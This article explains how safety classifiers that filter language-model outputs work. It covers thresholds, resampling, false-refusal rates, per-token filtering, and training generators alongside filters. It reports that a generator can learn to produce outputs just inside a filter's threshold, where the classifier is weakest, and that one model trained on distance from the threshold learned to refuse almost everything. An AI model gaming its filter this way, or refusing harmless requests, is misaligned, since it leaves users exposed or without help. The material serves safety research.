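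A separate percentile threshold for each prompt would equalise the rejection rates, but it would block harmless replies about cleaning and accept nearly everything about poisons. A safety filter therefore needs the same threshold for all prompts, and its refusals fall mostly on a few subjects. If 1 per cent of prompts resemble the poison question and the rest resemble the cleaning question, the overall refusal rate is 2.6 per cent, but a crime novelist who often asks about poisons will see a much higher rate.

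### An early filter that resampled

In 2022, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research built a filter to test how reliable a classifier could become. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote the next one, which was not allowed to introduce a physical injury. Daniel Ziegler, who led the work, told Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that the system could keep generating sentences until the classifier accepted one.

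In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) accepted a sentence only if their classifier put the chance of an injury below about 0.2 per cent. They chose the strictest threshold that did not noticeably reduce the quality of the writing. To measure quality, they asked people to compare a filtered and an unfiltered sentence for the same prompt. If filtering had no effect on quality, people would prefer the filtered sentence 50 per cent of the time. The researchers required the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for this rate to stay above 48 per cent.

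They then checked the chosen thresholds directly on 5,000 prompts. For each prompt, people compared a filtered sentence with an unfiltered one, and the filter automatically lost if none of 100 attempts passed it. Across four versions of the classifier, people preferred the filtered sentence between 49.2 and 49.6 per cent of the time.

The test set contained about 100,000 examples, of which 2,447 involved injuries. Each version of the classifier missed two or three of these and wrongly rejected about a quarter of the harmless examples. Redwood Research estimated that filtering reduced the share of sentences with injuries from 2.5 per cent to 0.002 or 0.003 per cent. These estimates are rough because there were so few misses. Two misses are consistent with a true miss rate of about 0.01 to 0.3 per cent of injuries.

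The classifier's many false rejections did little damage because the system drew a replacement each time, and the replacement was usually just as good. If the system had refused instead of resampling, about a quarter of harmless continuations would have become refusals. The researchers therefore measured the quality of the final sentences as well as the classifier's error rate.

The classifiers rejected about 25 per cent of random examples but 50 to 60 per cent of the sentences drawn during resampling, probably because difficult prompts need more draws. In the earlier example, the average rejection rate for the two questions is 31 per cent. But if sampling continues until each question has one accepted reply, the poison question takes 2.5 draws on average and the cleaning question 1.02, so 43 per cent of all draws are rejected.

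The researchers also trained the classifier on mistakes that people had deliberately searched for. This extra training roughly doubled the time people needed to find another mistake, from 13 to 26 minutes with software help and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The training had no measurable effect on the miss rate for ordinary text, where the original classifier with a strict threshold did equally well. Redwood Research later added a note that its announcement had been too positive given the "somewhat weak results". The project is good evidence that a strict threshold can work on ordinary text when resampling takes little compute, but weaker evidence that a filter can withstand people who are trying to make it fail.

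### Error rates when a filter refuses

A filter that blocks conversations is impractical if it rejects a quarter of the harmless ones. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test of classifiers that screen both users' prompts and the model's replies. The test used 10,000 artificial prompts written to obtain forbidden information. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that obtained it from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, which means they stopped about 95 per cent of the attempts that would have succeeded. On ordinary traffic, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

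*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later system that refuses 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic, or 500 conversations per million, compared with 3,800 per million at the earlier system's 0.38 per cent. A first classifier, which takes little compute, examines every conversation, and a second examines only those that the first flags as suspicious.

These figures describe two different systems, so they don't show what happens when a developer moves the threshold of one classifier. For a rough idea, suppose that harmless and harmful conversations have normally distributed scores with the same variance, and that one threshold gives the 2025 system's rates. Other thresholds for the same classifier would then give these results:

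| Harmless conversations refused | Harmful conversations caught |
|---|---|
| 5% | 99.6% |
| 0.38% | 95% |
| 0.05% | 85% |

In this example, moving the threshold to match the later system's rate of false refusals would raise the share of harmful conversations that get through from 5 to 15 per cent. A better classifier could reduce false refusals without letting more harmful conversations through.

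Most refusals can be mistakes even when the false-refusal rate is low. If 10 conversations in a million are harmful, a filter that catches 95 per cent of them and refuses 0.38 per cent of the rest makes about 400 false refusals for each correct one.

### Applying the threshold to each token

A filter can also intervene while the model is writing, which may avoid a refusal. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold on V, the probability that the base model will finish the current partial text safely. The sampler rejects any next token that would take V below a cutoff c and draws another. This is a hard filter on each token, with the smallest KL divergence from the base model that the cutoff permits at that step. Like other token-by-token filters, it does not reproduce the hard filter on finished texts.

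If V is exact and some token always passes, the method never makes a prompt's replies less safe on average. It also limits how often the filter interferes with a reply that would have been safe anyway. Let p be the base model's chance of answering the prompt safely. The proof has three steps:

1. Among replies that turn out to be safe, the average of (1 − V)/V stays the same from one token to the next. Its starting value is (1 − p)/p.
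2. For V to fall below c, this ratio must rise above (1 − c)/c.
3. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value has a chance of at most 1/k of ever reaching k times its starting value.

The share of safe replies that the filter interrupts is therefore at most

c/(1 − c) · (1 − p)/p.

Suppose the classifier's rejections in the earlier example are all correct, so p is 0.98 for the cleaning question and 0.40 for the poison question. A single cutoff again gives very different results for different prompts. With c = 0.2, the filter interrupts at most 0.5 per cent of the safe replies about cleaning and at most 37.5 per cent of the safe replies about poisons.

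Nobody knows V exactly, so Einbinder and colleagues trained a small network to estimate it from the language model's internal state. They then chose the cutoff c using a separate set of safe replies, so that the filter would interrupt no more than a chosen share of them. If none of a limited number of candidate tokens passes, the sampler uses the one with the highest estimate, so the practical version doesn't guarantee that every token meets the cutoff.

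The experiments used three language models with up to about 8 billion parameters and three sets of prompts. At a given level of safety, the method's replies stayed closer to the base model's than competing methods' replies did, and they were about as helpful. But the same language model supplied the safety labels for training the network and judged the final replies, so any errors it made would have affected both the training and the evaluation.

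Two of the competing methods aim to multiply each token's probability by exp(λV). This token-level tilt differs from the exact soft filter for finished texts. If a finished reply scores 1 when safe and 0 when unsafe, the exact filter weights each token by 1 + (exp(λ) − 1)V, which is linear in V. At λ = 10, the exact filter gives a token with V = 1 twice the weight of one with V = 0.5, while the token-level tilt gives it 148 times the weight. Errors in V therefore matter much more for the token-level tilt than for the exact filter.

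Einbinder and colleagues tested the effect of errors by adding random noise to the estimates. The table gives the share of harmless replies with no noise and with the most noise they added, which had twice the standard deviation of the estimates.

| Prompts | Base model | Threshold, no noise | Threshold, most noise | Tilt, no noise | Tilt, most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 93.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89% |
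| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 93.5% | 87.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 92.5% | 89.5% | 88.5% | 87% |

The threshold did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons, which included intermediate amounts of noise. But it was already ahead without noise, and it lost more performance to noise than the tilt did on two of the three sets, so this doesn't show that it is more robust. The tilt was also very weak. At λ = 0.2, it favours the safest possible token over the least safe by a factor of only 1.22, so noise could have little effect on it.

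### Training a generator to work with its filter

Resampling and refusals both become rarer if fewer of the generator's outputs fail the classifier. Redwood Research suggested training the generator with ordinary reinforcement learning until 99.9 per cent of its outputs pass, so that resampling would add almost no computation. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, argue that such training can push outputs to just inside the threshold, where the classifier is least reliable.

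For example, suppose a filter accepts outputs with an estimated chance of being safe of at least 90 per cent. Before training, 80 per cent of outputs pass, and 99 per cent of those are safe, so users see an unsafe output 0.8 per cent of the time. After training, every output passes with an estimate of 91 per cent. If the estimates are still right, users now see an unsafe output 9 per cent of the time, even though the pass rate has improved. With so many outputs near the threshold, small changes in the scores can also greatly change how many pass.

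Ball and Haupt propose Boundary Guidance, which rewards the generator for producing outputs whose classifier scores are far from the threshold on either side. As an output becomes more likely to be safe, showing it becomes more valuable and refusing it less so. If the threshold is where the two are equally valuable, an output at the threshold is the worst case for the whole system. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point, and the classifier's probabilities are right. An output with a 50 per cent chance of being safe is then worth 0 on average, whether it is shown or refused. Showing an output with a 90 per cent chance, or refusing one with a 10 per cent chance, is worth 0.8 on average.

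Ball and Haupt trained four language models on 7,880 prompts, including ordinary instructions and attempts to obtain harmful replies. The training reward was a reward model's score for usefulness plus the distance between the classifier's estimated probability of harm and 0.5. Another language model, GPT-4.1, scored the filtered results for helpfulness and harmfulness.

| Model | Helpfulness, before and after | Harmfulness, before and after |
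|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13 and 2.26 | 0.27 and 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 and 2.75 | 0.19 and 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63 and 2.66 | 0.07 and 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77 and 2.71 | 0.14 and 0.03 |

Harmfulness fell for every model. Helpfulness rose significantly for Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma-2-9B but did not change significantly for the other two. The comparison is with the untrained models rather than models trained to avoid rejection, so it shows that Boundary Guidance can improve a filtered system but not whether ordinary training pushes outputs towards the threshold. Each result comes from a single training run.

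The method depends on a good classifier. When the distance from the threshold was the only reward, the smallest model learned to refuse almost everything, and its helpfulness on harmless prompts fell from 3.14 to 1.24. With the same reward and a weaker classifier, Qwen2.5-7B became less harmful but also much less helpful. The method could also encourage outputs that the classifier confidently misjudges, since these are also far from the threshold.

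Rewarding distance from the filter's threshold on either side lets a clearly unsafe output receive as much reward as a clearly safe one, on the assumption that the filter will catch it. Ball and Haupt tested a version that encouraged clearly unsafe replies to unsafe prompts. Harmfulness rose for three of the four models because the filter missed some of those replies, and helpfulness fell for all four. A generator trained this way could also become dangerous if someone later replaced or removed the filter.

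### Finding rare bad outputs during training

Another approach is to train the model to produce bad outputs so rarely that the filter seldom has to act. Ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model produces it during training. If one output in a million is bad, a training run of 100,000 outputs has about a 10 per cent chance of including a bad one. Zhao and colleagues reversed the two filters to favour low scores for their method, RePULSe, which trains a second model to find bad outputs. The main model then learns to make those outputs less likely, while ordinary reinforcement learning keeps its average score high.

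Either reversed filter can serve as the second model's target, but the main experiments used the tilt, and the threshold did worse in limited tests. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is because a threshold gives the second model nothing to learn from when none of its samples score low enough, while a tilt always favours the lowest-scoring ones. The tilt's lack of a sharp cutoff is an advantage when searching for bad outputs, though it is a drawback when blocking them.

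The second model also needs to find many kinds of bad output. Zhao and colleagues therefore train it to minimise the KL divergence of the target distribution from its own, since the opposite direction would let it concentrate on a few kinds and leave the main model's other faults uncorrected.

In the small toxicity experiment, a language model completed "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of an offensive word. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it and ended much lower, with almost the same average score. Each RePULSe update needs about twice as many samples, so the researchers gave every method the same total number of samples, and RePULSe made half as many updates.
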